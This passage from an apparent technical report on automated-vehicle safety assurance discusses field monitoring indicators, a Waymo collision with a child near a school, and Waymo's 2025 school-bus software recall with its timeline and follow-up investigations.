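In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly after vehicles are on the road, by investigating defects. The vote does not change this by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin adopting all or part of a new regulation into national law, or to explain in writing why it cannot. Companies already have to report certain crashes to NHTSA. Consumer Reports wants those reports to include the miles driven, because nobody can calculate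 a crash rate without them.

China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

### Monitoring the claims in service

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers field monitoring. UL 4600 links this monitoring to the safety case through safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show that a claim is false. Useful indicators for the van include how often pedestrians emerge, its approach speed beside parked vehicles and its reaction time.

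An indicator can raise an alarm before anyone is hurt. Suppose the fleet records 130 emerging pedestrians in 100,000 km. Claim 4 allows for 100, and an excess of 30 would rarely occur by chance. At the new rate of 1.3e-3 per km, the planner is allowed to fail in at most 0.38% of encounters, so the 736 trials no longer support claim 2. The developer would need about 960 trials without a failure, even if it treated the new rate as exact.

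A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows why approach speed belongs among the indicators. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school, and NHTSA opened an investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Regulators first reported that she had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reported, based on video, that she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). She reported minor injuries.

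Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison reflects the car's fast reaction, but it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly with a crossing guard and other children nearby. With the reaction time and braking assumed for the van, a car that approaches at 17 mph and hits someone at 6 mph would have stopped in time if it had approached at about 16 mph. Blad reports that NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools, including whether they keep to speed limits.

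### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's recall over school buses is a well-documented case in which the planned behaviour itself was at fault. US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for such a bus drove on too early.

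Waymo's software had features to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, which included school buses. These features had caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to clear the road.

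In SOTIF terms, the insufficiency was a wrong ranking of two rules, and the new predictions activated it. Waymo doesn't specify whether the change involved retraining a network. Either way, earlier evidence about one feature was no longer valid because engineers had changed another part of the system. A regression test of prediction alone could have shown an improvement. Only a test of the whole system, with a bus that stays stopped long enough for the car to change its decision, would have exposed the fault.

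| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo's field monitoring detects |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on an urgent software change |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected vehicles in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
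| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that period. No collisions resulted. Monitoring worked in the sense that Waymo found the cause itself, but NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report about a car in Atlanta that had driven around a bus near children getting off.

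The update stopped cars from putting clearing the road ahead of their duty to stay stopped, but it probably did not address every cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, but Austin's school district alone had documented 19 violations by 20 November. Some of those violations may never have led to a citation, but violations also continued after the update. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported a twentieth in Austin by 1 December.

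A later case had a different cause, an error by the human safeguard. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Developers can test assistants on recorded scenes with known answers and require a second check before a car acts on an answer that its sensors contradict.

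Six vehicles passed that bus, and five of them were not Waymo's. This gives some support to Waymo's statement that it is safer around school buses than human drivers, although a single stop cannot establish a rate. Even a better average would not excuse a known fault that puts children in particular at risk.

NHTSA has since opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents happened after the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Part of that period fell in school holidays, when few buses run.

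Austin's school district had proposed another remedy in November 2025, a temporary restriction of the ODD. It asked Waymo not to drive in the district while students were boarding or leaving buses. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo had agreed. The district says Waymo refused. The restriction would have taken cars off the road at busy times, but it would have protected students from both the remote assistant's error and the software's, even before anyone had found either cause.
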